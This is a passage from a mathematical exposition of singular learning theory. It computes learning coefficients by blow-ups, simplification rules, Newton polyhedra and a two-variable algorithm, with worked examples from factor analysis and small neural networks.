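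$$K(g(u)) = a(u)\, u_1^{2k_1}\cdots u_d^{2k_d}, \qquad |\det g'(u)| = b(u)\, |u_1|^{h_1}\cdots |u_d|^{h_d},$$

where $a$ and $b$ are positive. The determinant of $g'$, the Jacobian factor, measures how much $g$ stretches volume. (For a general function the exponents can be odd. A divergence is never negative, so its exponents are even.)

The map has two more properties, which justify its use inside an integral. Away from the zeros of $K$ it is one-to-one with an analytic inverse, and the zeros themselves have no volume. It is also proper, meaning that the points of $M$ that map into a closed, bounded set themselves form a closed, bounded set, so finitely many charts cover everything that lies over $w_0$. Near $w_0$, the zeta function therefore becomes a finite sum of integrals of the kind

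$$\int u_1^{2k_1z+h_1}\cdots u_d^{2k_dz+h_d}\,(\text{positive factor})\,du .$$

The integral in each chart is a monomial integral, with $h_j$ now coming from the Jacobian factor. The coefficient $\lambda$ is the smallest ratio $(h_j+1)/(2k_j)$ across all charts, and $m$ is the largest number of coordinates that attain this ratio at a single point of $M$. Poles from different charts cannot cancel, because all the integrands are positive when $z$ is real.

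Ganev's simplified version of the theorem requires $g$ to be one-to-one everywhere except over the origin, which is too strong. For example, $x^2+y^2$, as a function of $x$, $y$ and $z$, vanishes along the whole $z$-axis. A map that is one-to-one away from the origin leaves the rest of the axis unchanged, so the function is still not a monomial at points on the axis arbitrarily close to the origin. The map has to alter every point of the axis. Ganev's own calculations do alter whole lines where necessary, so the error is only in the statement of the theorem.

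### Blowing up a point

The theorem promises a map but doesn't construct one. Calculations by hand usually build it from blow-ups, which work like polar coordinates with the slope of a line in place of its angle. To blow up the origin of the plane, set

$$x = u, \qquad y = uv .$$

Here $v = y/x$ is the slope of the line from the origin to $(x,y)$. The line $u = 0$ maps to the origin, with one point for each slope. The matrix of derivatives has rows $(1, 0)$ and $(v, u)$, so the Jacobian factor is $|u|$. This chart misses the vertical direction, whose slope is infinite. A second chart, $x = st$ and $y = t$, includes it and has the Jacobian factor $|t|$. The parts of the charts with $|v| \le 1$ and $|s| \le 1$ together cover the plane.

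In the two charts, $x^2+y^2$ becomes

$$u^2(1+v^2) \qquad\text{and}\qquad t^2(1+s^2) .$$

The factors in brackets never vanish. Both charts have a ratio of $(1+1)/2$, so $\lambda = 1$ and $m = 1$. The area of the disc $x^2+y^2 < \varepsilon$ is $\pi\varepsilon$, which is proportional to $\varepsilon$, as these values predict.

The same operation works on any number of coordinates. *Singular Learning Theory for Factor Analysis* (Drton, Gross and colleagues, 2025) uses blow-ups along a subspace $x_1 = \dots = x_c = 0$ of $d$-dimensional space. The $i$-th of the $c$ charts keeps $x_i$, multiplies each of the other $c-1$ vanishing coordinates by $x_i$, and leaves the remaining $d-c$ coordinates unchanged. Its Jacobian factor is $|x_i|^{c-1}$. The sum $x_1^2+\dots+x_c^2$ becomes $x_i^2$ times a positive factor, so $m = 1$ and $\lambda = c/2$, which equals the regular value $d/2$ when $c = d$.

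A single chart is sometimes the whole answer, because the parameter space has a boundary. Lin shows this with the function $xy^2$ on two triangles. Squaring his function gives $K = a^2b^4$, for which $\lambda = 1/4$ on the unit square. Now allow only parameters with $0 \le a \le b \le 1$. The substitution $a = uv$, $b = v$ turns this triangle into a square, with

$$K = u^2v^6$$

and Jacobian factor $v$. The ratios are $1/2$ for $u$ and $2/6$ for $v$, so $\lambda = 1/3$. On the square, the value 1/4 came from the line $b = 0$, which touches this triangle only at the origin. The other triangle, $b \le a$, has an entire edge on that line, and its coefficient is still 1/4.

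### Three blow-ups for the cusp

One blow-up is often not enough. Ganev's example $f = y^2+x^3$, whose zeros form a curve with a sharp point at the origin, needs three. This function is negative at $x = -1$, $y = 0$, so it isn't a divergence, but it still has an RLCT, defined through the volume where $|f| < \varepsilon$. Because $f$ can be negative, the exponents can be odd. A coordinate with exponent $k$ in $f$ and $h$ in the Jacobian factor has ratio $(h+1)/k$.

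The first blow-up gives $y^2(1+x^3y)$ in the second chart, where for brevity the new coordinates again have the names $x$ and $y$. Over the origin $y = 0$, so the bracket equals 1 and this chart is finished. In the first chart,

$$f = x^2(x+y^2), \qquad \text{Jacobian factor } |x| .$$

The line $x = 0$ and the parabola $x = -y^2$ are tangent at the origin, so this isn't a monomial times a nonvanishing factor. Blow up the origin again. The first of the new charts has $x^3(1+xy^2)$ and is finished. In the second,

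$$f = x^2y^3(x+y), \qquad \text{Jacobian factor } |x|y^2 .$$

Now three lines cross at the origin. A third blow-up separates them, and both of its charts are finished. The table lists the four finished charts and gives the original coordinates in terms of the final ones, $s$ and $t$.

| Original $(x, y)$ | $f$ | Jacobian factor | Ratio for $s$ | Ratio for $t$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $(st,\; t)$ | $t^2(1+s^3t)$ | $\lvert t\rvert$ | none | $1$ |
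| $(s,\; s^2t)$ | $s^3(1+st^2)$ | $s^2$ | $1$ | none |
| $(s^2t,\; s^3t^2)$ | $s^6t^3(1+t)$ | $s^4t^2$ | $5/6$ | $1$ |
| $(st^2,\; st^3)$ | $s^2t^6(1+s)$ | $\lvert s\rvert t^4$ | $1$ | $5/6$ |

In the last two rows the bracket does vanish at some points over the origin, where $t = -1$ in one row and $s = -1$ in the other. Near those points we can use $1+t$ or $1+s$ as a coordinate. It has exponent 1 and no Jacobian factor, so its ratio is 1. The smallest ratio is 5/6, and no point has two coordinates with that ratio, so $m = 1$.

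Rescaling confirms this value. Substituting $x = \varepsilon^{1/3}X$ and $y = \varepsilon^{1/2}Y$ gives $f = \varepsilon(Y^2+X^3)$ and $dx\,dy = \varepsilon^{1/3+1/2}\,dX\,dY$. The region $|f| < \varepsilon$ therefore has an area of about $\varepsilon^{5/6}$ times the area where $|Y^2+X^3| < 1$. That area is finite even though the region is unbounded, because its two arms narrow like $|X|^{-3/2}$.

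A normal model with mean $f = y^2+x^3$ and a true mean of zero has divergence $K = \frac12 f^2$, so $K < \varepsilon$ means $|f| < \sqrt{2\varepsilon}$. The exponent halves, so $\lambda = 5/12$.

### Rules that replace blow-ups

Three blow-ups are a lot of work for a two-term function of two variables, and the number of charts grows with the number of parameters. Kurumadani says a broadly applicable method for singular models is still hard to find. In practice, a few general rules take care of most of the calculation before any blow-up is needed. Lin proves all of them except the first, which he gives in a more general form that also covers blow-ups.

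**A smooth change of variables with a smooth inverse preserves $\lambda$ and $m$.** Furman's *Singular learning theory* gives the proof as a multi-step exercise. Such a change multiplies volumes by factors between two positive constants, so the powers of $\varepsilon$ and of the logarithm don't change. Blow-ups don't qualify because their Jacobian factor vanishes at some points.

**Replacing $K$ by a function within constant factors of it preserves $\lambda$ and $m$.** This is the comparison rule that removed the positive factor from a monomial. Lin uses it to remove logarithms as well. Suppose the data take finitely many values, with probabilities $p_i(w)$ under the model and $q_i > 0$ in truth. Both sets of probabilities sum to one, so

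$$K(w) = \sum_i q_i\Bigl(-\log\frac{p_i(w)}{q_i} + \frac{p_i(w)}{q_i} - 1\Bigr).$$

For $t$ near 1, the function $-\log t+t-1$ lies between two positive multiples of $(t-1)^2$, so $K$ is comparable to $\sum_i (p_i-q_i)^2$ near a true parameter. If the probabilities are polynomials in the parameters, this sum is also a polynomial.

**Only the ideal matters.** The ideal generated by functions $f_1, \dots, f_r$ is the set of all combinations $h_1f_1+\dots+h_rf_r$ with analytic coefficients $h_i$. If $g_1, \dots, g_s$ generate the same ideal, then $\sum g_j^2$ and $\sum f_i^2$ have the same $\lambda$ and $m$. The reason is the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality. Each $g_j$ is a combination of the $f_i$, so

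$$g_j^2 \le \Bigl(\sum_i h_i^2\Bigr)\Bigl(\sum_i f_i^2\Bigr),$$

and the $h_i$ are bounded on a compact set. The same bound holds with the roles exchanged, so the two sums are within constant factors of each other.

A two-dimensional normal model with mean $(a+b^2,\; ab)$ and a true mean of zero has $K = \frac12[(a+b^2)^2+a^2b^2]$. The substitution $a' = a+b^2$ is smooth and invertible, and it turns the generators into $a'$ and $a'b-b^3$. Subtracting $b$ times the first generator from the second leaves $a'$ and $-b^3$, so $K$ is comparable to $a'^2+b^6$. The rule for sums then gives $\lambda = 1/2+1/6 = 2/3$ without any blow-ups.

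Lin, like Drton and colleagues, defines the threshold for the ideal rather than for the sum of squares, so their threshold is $2\lambda$. For example, Drton and colleagues give a threshold of $c$ for the ideal generated by $c$ coordinates, whereas $\lambda$ is $c/2$.

**If the divergence is a sum of two parts in separate variables, then $\lambda = \lambda_1+\lambda_2$ and $m = m_1+m_2-1$.** The free energies of the two parts add, so the coefficients of their $\log\log n$ terms add too, which gives $m-1 = (m_1-1)+(m_2-1)$. For example, $a^2b^2+c^2d^2$ has $\lambda = 1$ and $m = 3$.

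Additivity of RLCTs is safe for divergences because two nonnegative terms cannot cancel. Ganev states it for sums of arbitrary analytic functions, where it can fail. It gives the correct value for the cusp, $1/2+1/3 = 5/6$, but $x$ and $y$ each have an RLCT of 1, and so does $x+y$, which is a single coordinate after a linear change of variables.

**When the divergence is a product of two factors in separate variables, $\lambda$ is the smaller of their coefficients, $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$.** The zeta functions multiply, so the pole closer to zero determines $\lambda$, and its order is $m$. If the two leading poles coincide, their orders add to give $m = m_1+m_2$. For example, a linear network with two inputs, one hidden unit and two outputs has divergence proportional to $(a^2+b^2)(c^2+d^2)$ when the true function is zero and the inputs are uncorrelated with unit variance. Each factor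 has coefficient 1 and multiplicity 1, so $\lambda = 1$ and $m = 2$.

Neither rule works when the variables overlap. Applied to $a^2+a^2$, the sum rule would give 1, and the correct value is 1/2.

Lin tests the approach on real data, a $3\times3$ table that classifies 132 schizophrenic patients by recovery time and by how often relatives visited them. The model has nine parameters and describes the table as a mixture of two hidden groups of patients. Lin treats the maximum likelihood distribution as the truth, which he admits is simplistic, and finds $\lambda = 7/2$ and $m = 1$. This agrees with a dimension count, since the model's tables have rank at most two and entries that sum to one, which leaves $c = 7$ dimensions and gives $\lambda = c/2 = 7/2$.

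The exact log probability of these data under the model and prior is $-273.19$, up to a constant shared by every method. The asymptotic formula gives $-280.80$ with a coefficient of 9/2, half the parameter count, and $-275.92$ with 7/2. The remaining error of 2.7 is not evidence against 7/2, because the formula omits a bounded term.

### Watanabe's Example 3.18

Example 3.18 in Watanabe's 2009 book shows both methods at work on the same function. Up to a constant factor, it is

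$$K(a,b,c) = (ab+c)^2+3a^2b^4 .$$

One regression model with this divergence, apart from a factor of 1/2, is

$$y = a(bx+b^2x^2)+cx+\text{noise},$$

where the input and the noise are standard normal and the true function is zero. The prediction is $(ab+c)x+ab^2x^2$. In its mean square, the cross term drops out because $\mathbb{E}[x^3] = 0$, and the factor 3 is $\mathbb{E}[x^4]$. The model is a tiny network. It has one hidden unit with input weight $b$, activation function $t+t^2$ and output weight $a$, and a direct connection $c$ from input to output.

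The true parameters satisfy $c = 0$ and $ab = 0$, so they form the $a$-axis and the $b$-axis. On the $a$-axis the hidden unit receives no input, and on the $b$-axis its output is multiplied by zero.

The rules give every local coefficient in two lines. Let $c' = ab+c$, a smooth invertible change with Jacobian factor 1, so that

$$K = c'^2+3a^2b^4 .$$

The term $c'^2$ contributes 1/2. On the $a$-axis, including the origin, $a^2b^4$ contributes 1/4, for a total of 3/4. On the rest of the $b$-axis, $b^4$ is a positive factor and $a^2$ contributes 1/2, for a total of 1. The multiplicity is 1 everywhere, and the global coefficient is 3/4. The normal mixture with both means free had a divergence of the same form, $\mu^2+a^2\delta^4$ near $a = 0$, so its coefficients are the same.

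Ganev gets these values by blow-ups. At the origin, one of his two routes starts by blowing up the line $a = c = 0$. One chart needs no further work, and in the other the function becomes $a^2[(b+c)^2+3b^4]$. He replaces $c$ by $c-b$ to get $a^2(c^2+3b^4)$, then blows up $b = c = 0$ twice. This gives four charts in all, which the table lists in final coordinates $u$, $v$ and $w$.

| Original $(a, b, c)$ | $K$ | Jacobian factor | Ratios for $u$, $v$, $w$ |
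|---|---|---|---|
| $(uw,\; v,\; w)$ | $w^2[(1+uv)^2+3u^2v^4]$ | $\lvert w\rvert$ | none, none, $1$ |
| $(u,\; vw,\; uw(1-v))$ | $u^2w^2(1+3v^4w^2)$ | $\lvert uw\rvert$ | $1$, none, $1$ |
| $(u,\; v,\; uv(vw-1))$ | $u^2v^4(w^2+3)$ | $\lvert u\rvert v^2$ | $1$, $3/4$, none |
| $(u,\; vw,\; uvw(w-1))$ | $u^2v^2w^4(1+3v^2)$ | $\lvert uv\rvert w^2$ | $1$, $1$, $3/4$ |

Every bracket is positive, and the smallest ratio is 3/4. You can check a row by substituting its map into $K$. In the third row, $ab+c$ becomes $uv^2w$, so $K = u^2v^4w^2+3u^2v^4$. Ganev's notes give the monomial in the fourth row with $w^2$ instead of $w^4$. With that exponent the ratio for $w$ would be 3/2, but the minimum would still be 3/4 because of the third row.

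The rest of the $a$-axis takes two more blow-ups and the rest of the $b$-axis one more. Replacing $c$ by $c-b$ in the middle of the calculation amounts to making the substitution $c' = ab+c$ after the first blow-up instead of before it, and this delay causes most of the work.

### Which true parameters to check

Resolving $K$ only at the point $(0,1,0)$ gives a coefficient of 1, which overestimates the global value. The global coefficient is the minimum of the local ones, so a calculation at any one true parameter gives only an upper bound.

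It is tempting to look only where $K$ vanishes to the highest order, meaning where the lowest-degree term of its Taylor series has the highest degree. Lin made a conjecture that would put the minimum at such a point. It fails for

$$K = x^4\bigl((x-1)^2+y^2\bigr)^3 .$$

At $(1,0)$ this function vanishes to order 6 and behaves like the sixth power of the distance, so the local coefficient is $2/6 = 1/3$. Along the line $x = 0$ it vanishes only to order 4, but the local coefficient there is smaller, at $1/4$. A high order in every direction from a point can leave less volume than a lower order along a whole line. The order doesn't help in Example 3.18 either, because it is 2 at every true parameter.

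A more reliable shortcut, which Drton and colleagues take from earlier work by Aoyagi, applies to homogeneous generators. Suppose that multiplying some of the parameters by $t$ multiplies each generator by a power of $t$, and that the prior is positive. Then the local coefficient is smallest where those parameters are all zero. Scaling by nonzero $t$ is a smooth invertible change of variables, so it preserves the local coefficient at a true parameter. As $t$ shrinks to zero, the scaled point enters every neighbourhood of the limit point, so the coefficient at the limit point can't be larger than at the original point. After the substitution in Example 3.18, the generators $c'$ and $ab^2$ are homogeneous in all three variables, so the global coefficient equals the local coefficient at the origin.

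### A factor model worked with the rules

Factor analysis explains the correlations among $p$ observed variables by a smaller number of hidden factors. With one factor $F$, each variable is $X_i = \ell_iF+\text{noise}$, where the noise has variance $\psi_i$ and is independent across variables. The covariance matrix has $\psi_i+\ell_i^2$ on its diagonal and $\ell_i\ell_j$ elsewhere. Suppose the variables are actually independent, with variances $\sigma_i^2$, and $p$ is at least 3.

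A normal model with a free covariance matrix is regular, so near the truth $K$ is comparable to the sum of squared errors in the matrix entries. Let $s_i = \psi_i+\ell_i^2-\sigma_i^2$ replace $\psi_i$ as a parameter, which is a smooth invertible change. The ideal is then generated by the $s_i$ and the products $\ell_i\ell_j$ with $i < j$. The $s_i$ contribute $p/2$ and leave

$$\sum_{i<j}\ell_i^2\ell_j^2 .$$

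This is homogeneous, so only the point where every $\ell_i$ is zero needs checking. Blow it up with $\ell_1 = u$ and $\ell_j = uv_j$ for the others. The sum becomes

$$u^4\Bigl(\sum_j v_j^2+\sum_{i<j}v_i^2v_j^2\Bigr), \qquad \text{Jacobian factor } |u|^{p-1} .$$

If some $v_j$ is nonzero, the bracket is positive, and the ratio for $u$ is $p/4$. If every $v_j$ is zero, the bracket is comparable to a sum of $p-1$ squares, which has learning coefficient $(p-1)/2$, and the product rule gives the smaller of $p/4$ and $(p-1)/2$, which is again $p/4$. The other charts are the same by symmetry. The total is $\lambda = p/2+p/4 = 3p/4$, with $m = 1$, compared with $p$ for half the parameter count.

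This agrees with the main theorem of Drton and colleagues. For a model with $k$ factors and a typical true covariance matrix that needs $r$ of them, they prove

$$\lambda = \frac{p(k+2)+r(p-k+1)}{4}, \qquad m = 1 .$$

For $k = 1$ and $r = 0$, the formula gives $3p/4$. For $k = r = 1$, it gives $p$, the regular value for $2p$ parameters.

The word "typical" is necessary because Drton and colleagues show that special one-factor matrices have smaller coefficients. We can use the rules to compute the coefficient for one such matrix, in which only the first two variables are correlated, with covariance $\tau \neq 0$. Here $\ell_1$ and $\ell_2$ are nonzero at every true parameter, so the generators $\ell_1\ell_j$ reduce to $\ell_j$ for $j \ge 3$. The ideal is then generated by the $p$ functions $s_i$, the function $\ell_1\ell_2-\tau$, and the $p-2$ remaining loadings. These $2p-1$ functions can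 all serve as coordinates, so $\lambda = p-\frac12$.

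## Newton polyhedra as a shortcut, and when it fails

For many divergences, the exponents of the power series alone determine $\lambda$ and $m$, so a drawing of the Newton polyhedron can replace the blow-ups. Alexander Varchenko introduced this method for functions in 1976, and Lin extended it to ideals. The method always produces a number, but that number is sometimes larger than $\lambda$.

### Drawing the polyhedron

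The Newton polyhedron, called the Newton polygon when there are two parameters, is built from the power series of $K$ around a true parameter, placed at the origin. The exponents of each monomial with a nonzero coefficient give a point, so $x^\alpha y^\beta$ gives $(\alpha,\beta)$. The polyhedron is the convex hull of these points and everything above and to the right of each one. The Newton distance $\delta$ is the smallest number for which $(\delta,\dots,\delta)$ lies in the polyhedron, and the method's value for $\lambda$ is $1/\delta$.

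For $x^4+y^6$ the marked points are $(4,0)$ and $(0,6)$. The polygon is the part of the positive quadrant on or above the segment that joins them, whose equation is $\alpha/4+\beta/6 = 1$. Setting $\alpha=\beta=\delta$ gives $\delta = 12/5$ and

$$\frac1\delta = \frac14+\frac16 = \frac5{12},$$

in agreement with the rule for sums.

A volume argument explains why this works when $K$ is a sum of monomials with even exponents and positive coefficients. Up to constant factors, such a $K$ is below $\varepsilon$ exactly when every one of its monomials is. For positive parameters below 1, write $w_j = \varepsilon^{t_j}$ with $t_j \ge 0$. The monomial with exponents $\alpha$ is then $\varepsilon^{\alpha\cdot t}$, which is at most $\varepsilon$ when $\alpha\cdot t \ge 1$. The parameters of about this size fill a volume of about $\varepsilon^{t_1+\dots+t_d}$, and the smallest exponent dominates. Therefore

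$$\lambda = \min\Bigl\{\,t_1+\dots+t_d \;:\; \alpha\cdot t\ge 1 \text{ for every exponent } \alpha,\; t_j\ge 0\Bigr\}.$$

For $x^4+y^6$, the constraints are $t_1\ge 1/4$ and $t_2\ge 1/6$, so the minimum of $t_1+t_2$ is $1/4+1/6=5/12$. In general, the point $(\delta,\dots,\delta)$ is at least some weighted average of the exponents $\alpha$ in every coordinate. So $\delta\,(t_1+\dots+t_d)$ is at least the same weighted average of the numbers $\alpha\cdot t$. Each of these is at least 1, so $t_1+\dots+t_d\ge 1/\delta$. By linear programming duality, some $t$ attains this bound.

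The same argument gives the multiplicity $m$. If a single $t$ attains the minimum, the volume has no logarithmic factor. If a segment of $t$ values attains it, parameters of many different sizes contribute equally, and the volume gains a factor of $\log 1/\varepsilon$. A $k$-dimensional set of minimisers gives $m = k+1$. In the drawing, $m$ is the codimension of the smallest face that contains the point where the diagonal enters. In the plane, $m$ is 1 if that point is in the interior of an edge and 2 if it is a corner.

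The polygon of $a^2b^2$, for example, is a quadrant with its corner at $(2,2)$. The diagonal enters at the corner, so $\lambda = 1/2$ and $m = 2$. The polygon of $a^2b^4$ has its corner at $(2,4)$. The diagonal enters at $(4,4)$, on the horizontal edge rather than at the corner, so $\lambda = 1/4$ and $m = 1$.

Lin proves that the polyhedron gives $\lambda$ and $m$ exactly whenever monomials generate the ideal of the model. He draws the polyhedron of the ideal, which is half the size of the polyhedron of $K$, so its distance gives $2\lambda$. The one-factor model with independent variables satisfies this condition in the coordinates $s_i$ and $\ell_i$. The harder part of that model, $\sum_{i<j}\ell_i^2\ell_j^2$, previously required a blow-up. The coordinates of each exponent in this sum add up to 4, and the average of all the exponents is $(4/p,\dots,4/p)$. Hence $\delta = 4/p$, and the contribution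 to $\lambda$ is $p/4$.

A prior or Jacobian factor changes the direction of the ray. If the density is proportional to $w_1^{h_1}\cdots w_d^{h_d}$, the volume near $t$ is about $\varepsilon^{\sum(h_j+1)t_j}$, so the ray through $(h_1+1,\dots,h_d+1)$ replaces the diagonal. If this ray enters the polyhedron at $c$ times that vector, then $\lambda = 1/c$. For example, for $a^2b^4$ with a prior proportional to $b$, the ray through $(1,2)$ enters at the corner $(2,4)$, which is twice that vector, so $\lambda = 1/2$ and $m = 2$. The exact integral gave the same values.

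### When the polyhedron is exact

Most divergences also contain terms that can be negative, and these may cancel the others in some directions, which can only make $K$ smaller. Near the origin, $K$ is at most a constant times the sum of the monomials at the corners of its polyhedron, so the volume where $K<\varepsilon$ is at least as large as the polyhedron predicts. So $1/\delta$ can be too large but never too small. Lin proves this bound for ideals, and Paemurru (2024), in *Reading the log canonical threshold of a plane curve singularity*, proves the corresponding bound for the complex version of the threshold in any number of variables.

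Varchenko's nondegeneracy condition rules out harmful cancellation. Each bounded face of the polyhedron, including corners and edges, has a face polynomial made up of the terms of $K$ whose exponents lie on that face. $K$ is nondegenerate if no face polynomial vanishes together with all its first derivatives at a point whose coordinates are all nonzero. In that case, the polyhedron gives the correct $\lambda$ and $m$.

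The condition is simpler to check for a divergence. Since $K$ is never negative, neither are its face polynomials, because each is a limit of rescaled copies of $K$. Any zero of a face polynomial is therefore a minimum, where the first derivatives vanish, so it is enough to check whether any face polynomial has a zero with all coordinates nonzero. Lin shows that one can do the same with any set of generators of the ideal, by keeping the terms of each generator that lie on the face and looking for a common zero.

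The polyhedron can give the wrong RLCT for a function that changes sign. The function $x+y$ is nondegenerate and has $\delta = 1/2$, so the polyhedron gives 2, but the RLCT is 1. Lin's theorem for single functions, as stated, omits this exception. The complex threshold can never exceed 1, and Paemurru adds this cap to two published formulas that lacked it. For a nondegenerate divergence such as $x^2+y^2+z^2$, the polyhedron correctly gives $3/2$ without a cap.

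### A failure worked in full

The smallest example of Sergeant-Perthuis and colleagues is a linear model with two inputs, two outputs and the weight matrix

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} x+y & x^2\\ x^2 & y^2\end{pmatrix}.$$

The true function is zero, so $K$ is comparable to the sum of the squared weights,

$$H = (x+y)^2+2x^4+y^4 = x^2+2xy+y^2+2x^4+y^4 .$$

The lowest edge of the polygon joins $(2,0)$ to $(0,2)$ and contains $(1,1)$, where the diagonal enters the polygon. The two terms of degree 4 lie above this edge, so they do not affect the polygon. The polygon therefore gives $\delta = 1$ and $\lambda = 1$, the value for a regular model with two parameters.

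The face polynomial of the edge is $x^2+2xy+y^2 = (x+y)^2$, which is zero at $(1,-1)$, so $H$ is degenerate. Along the line $y=-x$ the quadratic terms cancel and $H = 3x^4$, so the region $H<\varepsilon$ is much longer in this direction than the polygon implies.

To correct the value, use $u = x+y$ as a coordinate in place of $y$. This linear change has determinant 1, and with $y = u-x$

$$H = u^2+2x^4+(u-x)^4 = u^2+3x^4-4x^3u+6x^2u^2-4xu^3+u^4 .$$

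With exponents written in the order $(x,u)$, the lowest edge now joins $(4,0)$ to $(0,2)$. Its equation is $\alpha/4+\beta/2 = 1$. The other four terms lie strictly above it, since for instance $(3,1)$ gives $3/4+1/2 = 5/4$. The face polynomial of the edge is $u^2+3x^4$, which is zero only at the origin, so $H$ is nondegenerate in these coordinates and

$$\lambda = \frac1\delta = \frac12+\frac14 = \frac34, \qquad m = 1 .$$

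At $\varepsilon = 10^{-8}$ the region is about $0.0002$ wide in $u$ and $0.015$ long in $x$, and its area is $2.7\times10^{-6}$. An area proportional to $\varepsilon$ would be on the order of a hundred times smaller.

Dropping the terms above the edge would have been another mistake. Lin warns against this with the almost identical function $(x+y)^2+y^4$, whose threshold is also $3/4$, while the part on the edge, $(x+y)^2$, has a threshold of only $1/2$. In a degenerate case, the terms above the edge can affect the threshold even though the polygon does not depend on them.

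A poor choice of coordinates can make the Newton polyhedron give the wrong $\lambda$. Paemurru points out that after a typical linear change of variables, the polyhedron has just one bounded facet, on which all exponents have the same total degree. The polyhedron then depends only on the order $k$ to which $K$ vanishes, and it gives $\lambda = d/k$. For instance, replacing $x$ by $x+y$ in $x^4+y^6$ changes the polygon's value from the correct $5/12$ to $2/4$.

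Watanabe's Example 3.18 has the same problem in its original parameters. The function $(ab+c)^2+3a^2b^4$ expands to

$$a^2b^2+2abc+c^2+3a^2b^4 ,$$

and the point $(1,1,1)$ lies halfway between the exponents of $a^2b^2$ and $c^2$. The polyhedron gives $\lambda = 1$ and $m=2$. After the substitution $c' = ab+c$, it gives the correct values, $3/4$ and 1.

### A test for two variables

Nondegeneracy guarantees the correct value but isn't necessary for it. For two variables, Sergeant-Perthuis and colleagues use a weaker condition, which they call normalisation and take from earlier work on Varchenko's method. It compares $\delta$ with the multiplicities of the roots of a one-variable polynomial.

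For each edge of the polygon, factoring a monomial out of the terms of $f$ on that edge leaves a polynomial in $z = y^q/x^p$, where $p$ and $q$ are coprime whole numbers that describe the slope of the edge. The function is normalised if no real or complex root of any edge polynomial has multiplicity greater than $\delta$, and the threshold is then $1/\delta$.

For $H$ in its original coordinates, the edge polynomial is $z^2+2z+1 = (z+1)^2$, with $z = y/x$. Its root $-1$ has multiplicity 2, while $\delta = 1$, so the test fails. In the new coordinates, the edge polynomial is $z^2+3$, with $z = u/x^2$. Its two roots are simple and $\delta = 4/3$, so the test succeeds.

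Only the edge that the diagonal crosses needs checking, and only if $p$ or $q$ is 1. To see why, suppose a root has multiplicity $m'$. The edge must then rise by at least $qm'$, which forces

$$\delta \ge \frac{pq}{p+q}\,m' .$$

If $p$ and $q$ are both at least 2, the fraction is at least 1 and the test cannot fail. If $q = 1$, the fraction is $p/(p+1)$, which is at least $1/2$. By the same estimate, $\delta$ is at least half the degree of the edge polynomial, so at most one root can have multiplicity above $\delta$. If $f$ has rational coefficients, such a root must be rational, because an irrational root would share its multiplicity with at least one other root.

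The test guarantees $\lambda$ but not $m$. The function $(x^2-y^2)^2$ has $\delta = 2$, and its edge polynomial $(z^2-1)^2$ has two double roots, so it passes the test, and $\lambda = 1/2$ is correct. Since the diagonal meets the edge in its interior, we would expect $m = 1$. But with $u = x+y$ and $v = x-y$ the function is $u^2v^2$, so $m = 2$.

### An algorithm for any polynomial in two variables

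When the test fails with $q = 1$, the root $b$ that causes the failure corresponds to a curve $y = bx^p$ near which the terms on the edge almost cancel. Replacing $y$ by $y+bx^p$ moves this curve onto the $x$-axis. The substitution is smooth and invertible with Jacobian factor 1, so it preserves the threshold. Sergeant-Perthuis and colleagues repeat this substitution as follows, for a polynomial $f$ with rational coefficients and degrees $d_x$ in $x$ and $d_y$ in $y$.

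1. Draw the polygon of $f$, find $\delta$, and apply the test.
2. If $f$ passes, return $1/\delta$.
3. If it fails at a root $b$ with multiplicity $m' > \delta$, replace $y$ by $y+bx^p$ and go back to step 1.
4. Once $p$ has reached $(d_y+\frac12)d_x$, apply the test one last time. If $f$ still fails, return $1/m'$.

For $H$ both degrees are 4, so the bound is 18. The first pass finds $b = -1$ and $p = 1$ and replaces $y$ by $y-x$, which is the change of coordinates made by hand. The second pass returns $3/4$.

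The paper's theorems print the substitution with a minus sign, but only the plus sign in its pseudocode moves the curve to the axis. The pseudocode assumes that $q = 1$ at any failure. If the curve has the form $x = by^q$ with $q>1$, one has to exchange $x$ and $y$ first. Otherwise, the printed steps would accept $(x-y^2)^2$ and return $3/4$, although the threshold is $1/2$.

The first three steps are essentially Varchenko's method of finding good coordinates in two variables, and without the fourth they may never end. Take a normal model with mean $y-x-xy$ and a true mean of zero. Up to a constant,

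$$K = (y-x-xy)^2 ,$$

and $\lambda = 1/2$, because $y-x-xy$ can serve as a coordinate. The true parameters near the origin form the curve

$$y = \frac{x}{1-x} = x+x^2+x^3+\dots$$

Each substitution removes one term of this infinite series. After $k-1$ substitutions, the function is $\bigl((1-x)y-x^k\bigr)^2$. Its lowest edge joins $(2k,0)$ to $(0,2)$, so

$$\frac1\delta = \frac{1}{2k}+\frac12 .$$

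The successive values are $1, \frac34, \frac23, \frac58, \dots$, which approach $1/2$ without reaching it. The edge polynomial is always $(z-1)^2$, and its root has multiplicity 2, which exceeds $\delta = 2k/(k+1)$ for every $k$.

Here $d_x = d_y = 2$, so the stopping bound is 5. After five substitutions the polygon still gives $7/12$, the test fails again with $m' = 2$, and the algorithm returns the correct value, $1/2$.

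The bound comes from a limit on how closely two different curves in the zero set of one polynomial can follow each other. As a polynomial in $y$, $f$ has roots that are power series in $x$, possibly with fractional exponents and complex coefficients. The discriminant, a polynomial in $x$ of degree at most $(2d_y-1)d_x$, is built from the squared differences of these roots. If two different roots agreed in too many terms, the discriminant would vanish at $x=0$ to a higher order than its degree allows. Repeated factors of $f$ must first be reduced to single ones, because otherwise the discriminant is zero. Once the substitutions have gone past the bound, the $m'$ roots that still agree must be identical. In coordinates that straighten their common curve, the diagonal meets the polygon on a horizontal edge at height $m'$, so the threshold is $1/m'$.

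Two years earlier, Paemurru had noted that repeated substitutions could approximate the complex threshold to any accuracy but didn't necessarily give it as an exact fraction. He suggested that a bound on the denominator would be enough to fix this for polynomials. It can't be fixed for power series in general, because no algorithm can even decide from a series's terms whether it is zero. Sergeant-Perthuis and colleagues instead bound the number of substitutions, and obtain exact fractions for every polynomial. The number of arithmetic operations grows at most like $d_x^2d_y^4$, apart from logarithmic factors.

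### Exact values for repeated layers

Sergeant-Perthuis and colleagues apply the algorithm to deeper versions of the network behind $H$. Each network applies the same matrix $W$ a total of $L$ times and raises every coordinate to the power $r$ between applications. The true function is again zero. The table lists the local learning coefficients at the origin, with dashes where the computation took more than an hour.

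| | $L=1$ | $L=2$ | $L=3$ | $L=4$ | $L=5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $r=2$ | 3/4 | 1/4 | 3/28 | 1/20 | 3/124 |
| $r=3$ | 3/4 | 3/16 | 3/52 | 3/160 | – |
| $r=4$ | 3/4 | 3/20 | 1/28 | – | – |

All the computed values satisfy

$$\lambda = \frac{3(r-1)}{4(r^L-1)} .$$

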